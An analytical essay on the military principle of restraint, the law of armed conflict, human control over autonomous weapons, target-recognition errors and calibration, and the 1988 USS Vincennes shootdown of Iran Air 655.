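# Restraint in the use of AI-enabled weapons and the risk of attacking the wrong target without human control

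## What restraint means and how it differs from the law of armed conflict

Restraint is a principle of United States joint doctrine, the written guidance that the American military services follow when they fight together. Under this principle, a force should avoid unnecessary violence, including violence that the law would allow. The principle grew out of peacekeeping and counterinsurgency, and it is meant for commanders and soldiers who decide for themselves when to fire.

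Some weapons now automate part of that decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons existed before modern AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals and even landmines fit the usual definition. Newer weapons carry software that classifies what a camera or radar detects, and the software can be wrong. An engagement is a single use of a weapon against a target. An erroneous engagement is an attack on a person or object that the force did not intend to attack or was not entitled to attack.

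Error and lack of restraint are separate failures. When German troops in Afghanistan mistakenly killed six Afghan soldiers in 2010, it was an erroneous engagement however careful the troops had been. An attack can also lack restraint without any error, as when a weapon hits the intended enemy vehicle but a sensible commander would have held fire.

### The principle in doctrine

The US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes restraint as a way to prevent unnecessary force, which it defines as force used "when better methods of achieving the objective exist". The Army took the principle from Joint Publication 3-0, *Joint Campaigns and Operations*, whose June 2022 edition is the main American text on how the services operate together. An airstrike that kills a mortar team is useful, but it is unnecessary in this sense if a patrol could have captured the team at acceptable risk. The risk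 to the patrol matters because the Army describes restraint as a balance between security, the conduct of operations and national objectives.

In American military planning, a "restraint" is also an order from a higher command that prohibits some action, such as flying aircraft across a line on the map. *Know When to Hold'em* (Knott, 2010), a paper written by a US Army major at the Naval War College, distinguishes this meaning from the principle of restraint, which leaves the choice to the commander.

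Restraint is newer than the nine traditional principles of war (objective, offensive, mass, economy of force, maneuver, unity of command, security, surprise and simplicity), which derive from the work of J.F.C. Fuller, a British officer who wrote in the early twentieth century. Those nine concern how to defeat an enemy army, and several of them favour using more force sooner. In 1993 the US Army published a separate set of six for "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping. *Following the Principles* (Dougherty, 2011) lists them as objective, unity of effort, legitimacy, perseverance, restraint and security. Another US Army manual kept the two lists apart, applying the older one to combat and the newer one to operations without direct combat.

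That separation ended in September 2006, while American troops were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Operations* (2006) absorbed the joint manual on operations other than war and dropped the category. It moved three of that manual's principles, perseverance, legitimacy and restraint, into a single list of twelve. Perseverance is readiness for a long commitment, since some operations take years. Legitimacy is the legal and moral authority of an operation, as audiences at home and abroad perceive it. Restraint protects legitimacy, and through it the support that a long campaign needs.

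The joint text that Knott quotes gives the reason for the addition: "A single act could cause significant military and political consequences". The gain from one engagement is usually local and fixed, perhaps a few fighters or a vehicle, but the harm has no such limit. Excessive force antagonises the people who witness it, damages the standing of the side that used it and can raise the standing of the enemy. Even a lawful attack can do this damage, because legitimacy depends partly on perception.

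Knott's main example is an American helicopter attack in Baghdad in 2007, which became notorious when WikiLeaks released the cockpit video three years later. The crew fired into a group that included several armed men and many unarmed civilians, two of them Reuters employees. They then fired on a van whose occupants were trying to pick up a wounded man, injuring two children inside. Knott does not settle whether the crew kept within their orders. He thinks the attack was wrong either way and gave the insurgents material for recruitment.

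Bob Weimann, a retired Marine officer whose article Knott disputes, criticized the three additions as a legal matter that had entered doctrine because of bad press about war crimes. He thought the search for legitimacy led to junior troops being prosecuted for failures that began with their generals. Other critics complained that tighter limits on force constrained commanders and endangered their soldiers. John Waghelstein, a retired Special Forces colonel who had studied small wars, welcomed the additions as an overdue admission of shortsightedness.

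Knott answers the complaint that restraint endangers troops by arguing that it may raise their risk for a time but lowers it over a whole campaign. This is plausible, but he argues from cases and moral principle and does not measure the risk. Dougherty's study of eight operations between 1945 and 1999 comes closer to a test. He found that a balanced application of the six principles reliably predicted how each operation turned out. But eight cases are few, and he also found that several of the principles were related to one another, so the result cannot isolate the effect of restraint.

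A harder dispute is over whether restraint applies only to peacekeeping and counterinsurgency. If so, it has little bearing on an air-defence battery in a war between large armies, where autonomous weapons have some of their most obvious uses. The US Army allows either reading. It explains the three principles added to the original nine by the needs of operations other than large-scale combat, and accepts that they do not apply equally everywhere. But under objective, the first of the nine, it warns that commanders cannot separate the objective from restraint and legitimacy. The wider reading seems better, because an attack on a neutral ship would also do political damage in a great-power war. The damage might even be greater, since the attack could bring another state into the fighting.

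Restraint is a principle of joint doctrine, which is advice. In 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described that doctrine as authoritative and expected commanders to follow it except in exceptional circumstances. Since January 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs' page for the *Joint Publications Operations Series*, it has been "official advice", and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. Restraint therefore depends on a person being there to exercise that judgment.

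Restraint is not one of the British principles of war. The nearest British idea is minimum necessary force, which officers developed in colonial policing and in support of civil authorities, and which Charles Gwynn set out in *Imperial Policing* in 1934. It mostly governs how much force to use once some is needed. When British soldiers assist the police, it also has legal weight, because the ordinary criminal law allows them only reasonable force. The American principle of restraint also covers whether force is the right method at all, but it lacks that legal backing. In NATO operations, commanders impose much of this restraint through the orders they issue for a particular campaign. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force in Afghanistan, compared an army that answers every insurgent attack conventionally to a bull charging a matador's cape. He tightened the limits on his troops'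 use of airstrikes, night raids and the escalation of force.

### The legal rules on attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Armed forces tend to use the first name, and the Red Cross and many diplomats the second. The rules come from custom and from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts much of its content as customary law.

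Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage. A civilian bridge can therefore become a military objective once tanks begin to cross it. Similarly, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack for as long as that lasts, while a soldier who surrenders gains it. An attacker therefore has to do more than tell a rifle from a shovel, because whether an attack is lawful also depends on what people are doing and what an object is for.

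An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that a commander expects to harm civilians excessively in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The rule sets no ratio of civilian to enemy deaths. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count, and neither does political damage to the attacker's own cause, so a strike that kills no civilians but wrecks a peace negotiation easily passes the test.

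Precautions make the other two duties workable. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as possible. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the decision to fire, for as long as stopping the attack is feasible. How these duties apply to a weapon without an operator is legally disputed.

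### What the law permits, what orders permit and what restraint advises

Rules of engagement stand between the law and the commander's own judgment. They are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, follows joint doctrine in defining them as directives from a competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits for starting or continuing combat. Their purposes include passing guidance from the president and the secretary of defense down to deployed units and controlling the move from peacetime to combat.

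Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what it forbids. The law may let a pilot attack an enemy lorry on sight, while the rules for that campaign require a second source of identification, or a colonel's approval if the lorry is near a school. A pilot who fires without the required approval has disobeyed an order, even if the attack was lawful. The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities*, a set of training slides, presents a commander's authority as the combined product of law, policy and guidance. Restraint concerns the choices that these leave to the commander, so a commander who ignores it may not have broken any rule.

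A hypothetical case shows how restraint differs from the law. An enemy lorry carrying mortar rounds has run out of fuel on a road outside a small town, with two soldiers sitting in the cab. The lorry is a military objective and the soldiers are combatants, so the principle of distinction allows the attack. The nearest house is 600 metres away and the road is empty, so the commander expects no civilian casualties. A surveillance drone has watched the lorry for an hour and confirmed these facts. The rules of engagement for the area permit strikes on enemy military vehicles more than 300 metres from a dwelling.

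The commander should still leave the lorry alone, for reasons the drone's picture does not show. The rounds cannot reach the mortars without fuel. A patrol is due on that road before dark and could take the lorry, the ammunition and two prisoners who may know where the mortars are. That morning the town council began telling the force where the enemy laid mines, and an explosion at the edge of town could end those conversations. There is a better method of achieving the objective, which is almost exactly how the Army words its test. If a fuel tanker set out towards the lorry, the answer might change within minutes.

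Perfect recognition software would not have helped here. It could correctly identify the lorry, its load and its crew, measure the distance to the nearest house, and determine that every legal and written condition for an attack was met. The reasons not to strike came from the patrol schedule and a conversation in a council office. A programmer could add either fact to a weapon's instructions only if somebody had foreseen that it would matter.

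Lawyers disagree about how far restraint goes beyond what the law already requires. In guidance from 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that force against a lawful human target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. On that view, the law would sometimes require capture, and part of what American doctrine treats as advice would become a legal duty. The United States and many military lawyers reject such a general rule. Even if the committee were right, its argument concerns force against people, so the commander would still decide how to weigh the political consequences of destroying an empty vehicle.

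### The person's position in the loop

Whether anyone can use this kind of information depends on how much control a person has over the weapon. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement beforehand. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon engages and nobody can intervene. What the person can know and stop also changes over the course of an attack, from detection to impact.

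| Point in the attack | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sees the contact and can ask for another look | Sees the contact, often among many others | Sees nothing, and has only the information from before activation |
| Identification | Can check the machine's label against other information before anything fires | Can check the label if there is time before the weapon fires | Cannot question the label |
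| Decision to attack | Must approve, or nothing fires | Must object, or the weapon fires | Has no part in it |
| Flight | Can stop the attack only if the weapon accepts an abort command | Can stop the attack only if the weapon accepts an abort command | Cannot stop it |
| Impact | Can see the result and refuse the next attack | Can see the result and halt the system | May learn of it hours later, or never |

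The largest change comes at the decision to attack. With a person in the loop, the weapon does not attack until that person approves, whereas with a person on the loop, it attacks unless that person intervenes, even if they are distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming. Supervision can therefore prevent an attack only if the supervisor has time to notice the weapon's choice of target, understand it and react before the weapon fires. If a system fires eight seconds after it classifies a target and the supervisor needs twelve seconds to doubt the classification, the supervisor cannot stop that shot.

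Human approval can also provide little protection against a mistaken attack. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that an AI system influences people's decisions even if it only combines sensor data into a shared picture and recommends nothing. An operator who approves an attack on a symbol marked "hostile" may have no other view of the object it represents. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it, makes this worse because correct and mistaken labels look the same on the screen. Human approval protects against error only if the person has some independent information and the time to use it.

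The word "autonomous" covers more than one loop position. The Pentagon's definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote as the standard one, includes weapons with and without human supervision, so a system with a human on the loop counts as an autonomous weapon. The same machine can also change position. Many air-defence systems have one mode that waits for approval and another that does not, and a drone whose operator loses the radio link may carry on alone if its software allows it. Hepworth and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum, with functions such as movement, sensing and attack under different degrees of human direction.

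When nobody is in or on the loop, the last human decision is to activate the weapon. A commander can still show restraint at that point by keeping the search area small, limiting the hours of operation, narrowing the list of targets or not launching at all. Hepworth and colleagues think the human role in military practice naturally moves from control to command as machines become more autonomous, and they regard constant control of each action as micromanagement. They draw on mission command, in which leaders state their intent and how much risk they accept, then trust subordinates to work out the details.

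The comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates is weakest on restraint. A lieutenant who understands the commander's intent can decide not to attack the lorry because of something the council said at noon, even though no order mentioned it. According to the joint text that Knott quotes, restraint works best when the rules of engagement issued at the start of an operation cover "most anticipated situations". In ordinary operations, the person about to fire decides what to do in situations nobody anticipated. An unsupervised autonomous weapon has only its settings and software to handle those situations, and the commander may have chosen the settings hours earlier and many kilometres away. It is unclear who exercises restraint when nobody decides on the individual attack.

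## How a weapon misreads the area it operates in: a worked example

Before an autonomous weapon attacks, its software picks out objects in the sensor image, assigns each one to a class and gives that label a score. If the score passes a threshold, the weapon steers towards the object and strikes. An error at one step carries over into the next, and without an operator there is no independent check between them.

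### From the sensor to the attack

The sensor limits every later step. Glare from snow can blind a camera, and thick foliage can mask the heat of an engine. Range is another limit, and accounts of it differ. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recognition software on Ukrainian drones can lock on to targets up to 2 kilometres away. But Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

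The software then has to find anything in the image that might be a target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition from radar images, calls this detection and separates it from classification, which identifies what the software has found. A detector can miss an object or report one that does not exist. Armed forces rarely publish such failures, so *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses crash reports from self-driving cars in California. In half of the 2023 crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, which Cummings attributes to the car braking hard for obstacles that were not there. Missed objects accounted for another 10%. The share caused by false detections is probably lower than half, because about 30% of crashes between ordinary cars are also rear-end collisions.

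Classification software learns from labelled images to use whatever distinguishes the classes, including the ground around the vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this effect with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, identified the correct type in 96.8% of other images from those scenes, but in only 22.8% of nearly 78,000 images from a factory site, a city and woodland.

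In a separate test, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image. A network trained on these images still identified the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, mostly because certain vehicles often appeared against certain backgrounds. In the new scenes, blanking out the background instead raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing errors.

Camouflage also lowers accuracy. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), by Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The researchers tested it on seven of those kinds, using 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones. On a scale to 100 that combines identifying a vehicle correctly with locating it correctly in the picture,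 the detector scored 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the second score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss.

Neither experiment measures how often a weapon would attack civilians. Shaya used only civilian vehicles, and Stein and colleagues used only military ones. A wrong label in the camouflage test could be as harmless as mistaking one enemy howitzer for another or as serious as mistaking an ally's tank for an enemy's. The photographs were also mostly close-ups from ground level, an easier view than a drone usually gets. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage.

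An inflatable decoy has the outline that the software has learned to associate with a real tank, so the software may mistake it for one. Damage can confuse the software too. A burnt-out tank still has a tank's shape although it is no longer worth attacking, and a civilian lorry with a crushed cab may not resemble anything in the training data. An enemy can also design camouflage to fool the software, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found that such camouflage kept working in different weather and at other locations of the same type.

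The software attaches a score to each label. Many classifiers compute it with a function called softmax, which exponentiates the raw output for each class and divides it by the sum for all classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities. But as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out, the calculation doesn't guarantee that a label with a score of 0.9 is correct nine times in ten. The weapon attacks if the score exceeds a threshold someone chose in advance. With a higher threshold, it attacks fewer civilian vehicles but also lets more military ones escape.

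A correct decision can still go wrong during the flight. In combat footage from January 2024 that Stepanenko describes, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, some drones find their way by comparing the camera's picture with stored maps and images. If shelling has flattened a landmark on the map, the weapon may search the wrong village, where its classifier will still work normally. An old map can also show a barracks where there is now a clinic.

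Civilians can also arrive after launch. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. In that time a bus can pull up beside the target lorry, and software that tracks only the lorry will not detect the bus.

### Errors about the object and errors about its situation

In most of these cases the software is wrong about what or where an object is. It can also identify the object correctly but be wrong about what it is being used for or what the people there are doing. A soldier who surrenders still wears a uniform and may still have a rifle within reach. A minibus that carried fighters at dawn may take children to school at eight, and it will look the same.

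More training images should reduce errors about objects, but they help less with errors about situations, because an image may not show what is happening. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. He argues that software cannot replace human judgment at all in close combat on the ground.

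The example does not fully support that conclusion. Software can learn to recognize some signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, and a frightened soldier can misread the same child. But the soldier can shout a warning, watch for another minute or ask somebody who knows the street, while a weapon that can only attack or ignore what it finds can do none of these things.

### An invented example with 200 vehicles

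In this invented example, an area holds 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones. A classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, and autonomous weapons attack everything it flags. On average they attack 9.5 military vehicles (95% of 10) and 9.5 civilian vehicles (5% of 190). Half of the attacks are therefore on civilian vehicles, although the classifier is right about 95% of the vehicles of each type.

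The cause is the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area. If there were 100 of each, the same classifier would produce 95 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones. A manufacturer testing with that mix could truthfully report that 95% of flagged vehicles were military. A commander who relied on that figure in the original area would badly underestimate the share of wrong attacks. To reduce wrong attacks there to 10% of the total, the classifier would have to flag about 0.6% of the civilian vehicles instead of 5%.

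Now suppose a person reviews every flagged vehicle before the attack and never stops a correct one.

| Reviewer | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Stops 20% of false alarms | 9.5 | 7.6 | about 44% |
| Stops 80% of false alarms | 9.5 | 1.9 | about 17% |

Both reviewers are humans in the loop, but only the more careful one makes much difference. Which reviewer is more realistic depends largely on automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments. A real reviewer would also stop some correct attacks.

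These figures are averages, and errors may come in clusters. Fog, or a local type of tractor missing from the training data, could cause the weapon to misidentify many vehicles at once, so there might be no wrong attacks one day and thirty the next.

### When a probability is high enough to attack

Whether a 17% share of wrong attacks is tolerable depends on what a wrong attack costs and what a correct one gains. Let p be the probability that the target is military, B the benefit of a correct attack and C the cost of a wrong one. Holding fire counts as zero. The expected value of attacking is then

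pB − (1 − p)C

and the attack is worth making only if this is more than zero. That requires pB > (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold rule:

p > C/(B + C)

If a wrong attack does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, so that C = 9B, the threshold is 9B/10B, or 90%. At that threshold, the weapons in the invented example should not attack anything, because a flagged vehicle has only a 50% chance of being military. The more careful reviewer raises the chance to 83%, which is still too low. A reviewer would have to stop about 89% of the false alarms to reach 90%.

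Doctors use the same rule when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H is its harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 10%. For an attack whose possible harm is nine times its benefit, the threshold is 90%.

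The rule does not determine how large B and C are, and people will disagree about both. It is also not a legal test, because it is illegal for a force to attack a vehicle it believes is civilian, however large the benefit.

So far, the only alternative to attacking has been to hold fire and gain nothing. In practice a commander can often wait, look from another angle or send a patrol. Let W be the expected value of waiting, including the risk that the target escapes or attacks first. Attacking now is better only if pB − (1 − p)C > W, which gives

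p > (C + W)/(B + C)

With C = 9B, the threshold for attacking rises from 90% to 95% if waiting is worth half as much as a correct attack (W = 0.5B). If waiting is worth as much as a correct attack, even certainty that the target is genuine is not enough. This was true of the enemy lorry stranded without fuel, because a patrol could capture it. Restraint is often right when the target is genuine but a better method exists, so the calculation needs to include W, which a weapon that checks only what the target is leaves out.

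De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, show how much the option to wait for more information can matter in medicine. For stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, doctors' choices implied that treatment was justified when the probability of tuberculosis was above 79.6%. When a further test was available, treating at once made sense only above 97%. For unstable patients the two thresholds were 3.4% and 23%, because delay was more dangerous. A ship's crew with a missile apparently on its way is in a position closer to the unstable patient's, and waiting may do more harm than good.

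Waiting also helps less if the weapon only repeats the same observation with the same software. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models, not weapons, on questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model answered four versions of it correctly, four times each, they averaged 85.8%. If the errors had been independent, that average would have been roughly 60%, so the models must have tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. If a weapon's errors cluster in the same way, a view from another angle or a report from a person nearby is more useful than a second identical image.

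The threshold rule also requires a probability, but the weapon has only a score. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration often breaks down in new conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts an early case, which a US Air Force general described in 2021. Experimental software had learned to recognise a missile from images taken at an oblique angle, and testers then gave it images taken from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, while its scores implied 90%. If C = 9B, an attack with a true probability of 90% breaks even. At 25%, each attack loses 6.5B on average, but a weapon that relied on the scores would still attack.

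Confidence scores may not show that conditions have changed. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) found that using a vision system's confidence scores to distinguish altered images, such as dark or blurred ones, from familiar ones was barely better than chance. A separate anomaly detector did much better, so the problem can be at least partly solved.

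Shaya found a related fault in radar recognition. When the training data covered 30 vehicle types at a new viewing angle but left out ten others, the network recognised those ten only 9.0% of the time. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. Shaya proposes that the software pass an image to an analyst whenever the angle is too far from anything in its library. That would be a sensible precaution, but a weapon without an operator has no analyst to pass it to. The weapon could hold fire instead, but it would then miss more targets.

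Engineers can recalibrate scores after training, but this does not restore the detector's lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the scores more accurate, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air. An accurate low score can stop an attack. However, recalibration normally needs labelled examples from the new conditions, and a force may have none before the first attack.

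### Why reliability is not a single number

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability, in response to critics who often say autonomous weapons are too unreliable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam sometimes in a forest and often in a sandy desert, though less often if the marine using it keeps it clean. Reliability is therefore better judged for a given task, in given conditions, with a given user. For an autonomous weapon, the user includes the crew that maintains it and decides where to send it.

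The same article describes "predictable misbehavior". An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source within its search area and generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it hits an airport's radar, it has worked as designed, and whoever launched it near an airport is at fault.

According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the American targeting system Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, so a commander could learn little from the average about how well it would work in fog.

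Training that greatly improves a model's accuracy on clear pictures can help much less when snow obscures the target. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) gave a general image model extra training to classify 18 types of military vehicle. This raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. They also covered the pictures with increasing amounts of simulated snow, from none to complete cover. Averaged over all those levels, accuracy works out at about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it.

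This argument counts equally against blanket claims that autonomous weapons are unreliable and blanket assurances that they are safe. It also puts a heavy burden on the user, who must know the conditions at the time of the attack and how the weapon behaves in them. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a 2021 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, doubts that this is always possible. Battlefield data will differ from test data, and some of the resulting failures will be "inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

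Self-driving cars provide some evidence for Holland Michel's view. According to Cummings, developers had expected missed objects and poor planning, but not false detections or trouble with other people's unexpected actions. These two problems together accounted for 83% of the crashes and emerged only on real roads. Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI rather than rely on simulation. A test range can reproduce dust, camouflage and jamming, but the behavior of a particular town's residents once the fighting reaches them is much harder to reproduce.

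## Air-defence errors under human supervision: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootings of 2003

The longest public record of highly automated weapons hitting the wrong target comes from air defence, mostly from two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each has an automatic mode, with a human on the loop, and a slower mode, with a human in the loop.

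On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen.

### Why armed forces automated air defence

The argument for automating air defence is speed. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces American efforts to automate it back to the Japanese suicide raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic bombers. The systems of the 1950s combined radar reports and showed operators which defences were in range, but people still ordered each attack. Aegis and Patriot introduced automatic modes in the 1980s for raids too large for people to handle one target at a time.

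A missile flying at 300 metres a second that first appears on radar 24 kilometres away will arrive in 80 seconds. In that time the crew must notice it, identify it, decide whether to fire, and launch an interceptor early enough to reach it. Ballistic missiles are faster, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers engagements against them too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step.

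People can also die when a defence system or its crew does not fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the jet. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. Ding (2024) cites the government audit that traced the failure to a software fault. A small timing error had grown over days of continuous running, until the radar searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

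Waiting can therefore have a negative value in the threshold rule from the previous section. If the expected loss from waiting is four times the benefit of a correct attack, the 90% threshold in the example there falls to 50%. A ship's crew may then be right to fire at something even when they are far from sure what it is. In a related allowance, the US directive on autonomous weapons does not require its special senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack.

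### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. After the attack on the Stark, the United States had told its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. Iran Air 655 took off from there for Dubai on the morning of 3 July, 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats.

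The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the fullest account of what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from the ship's computers.

The radar picked up the airliner at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Radio warnings began two minutes later. At about 10:20 another operator reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the aircraft soon appeared on the main display as an F-14. The captain, Will Rogers, told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters, which had no data link to check the identification, agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first.

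Around this time, an officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Within the next two minutes, operators began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24, and two missiles hit the airliner 8 nautical miles from the ship.

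The crew's picture of the aircraft in those last minutes differed from the computer's in almost every respect that mattered.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing, and just under 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, with several operators recalling 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
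| Speed near launch | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, on a steady course | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The operator's query device did not follow moving targets automatically, and he left it set to the area of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty's team concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The code may therefore have been genuine but sent by another aircraft.

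The altitude error is harder to explain. The operator who gave most of the reports announced with growing urgency, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which he became convinced that a fighter was attacking and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that belief. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused the altitude with the range, which was falling.

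Rogers could not easily catch the mistake, because the large screens in front of him did not show current altitude. He relied on spoken reports from his air-warfare officer, who did not check the correct figure on the console directly in front of him. That officer later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Some operators also misremembered the altitude. The 7,800 feet they recalled was the airliner's altitude about half a minute after the first missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea.

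On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two crew members recognised the aircraft as a regular Iranian pilgrim flight, and the captain judged it no threat. But his decision was easier, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, approaching the ship and ignoring warnings.

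Better data might not have been enough to prevent the attack. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and an airliner had few ways to prove that it was not a threat. Its pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the other warnings went out on a military one. The messages did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The airliner's steady climb along an airway was the best available evidence that it was harmless, but the ship's crew had misread it as evidence of an attack.

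CNAS blames cognitive overload and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the attack. This is plausible for the altitude error, because the computer had the correct altitude throughout. Automation would have helped less with the presumption that the aircraft was hostile, which came from people and their orders.

The inquiry found no culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist wanted to censure the air-warfare officer, but the secretary of defense withdrew the letter. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The findings on blame deserve some caution because the American military was judging itself. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had claimed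 otherwise in their warnings. The data tapes are much stronger evidence because they contradicted the ship's own crew.

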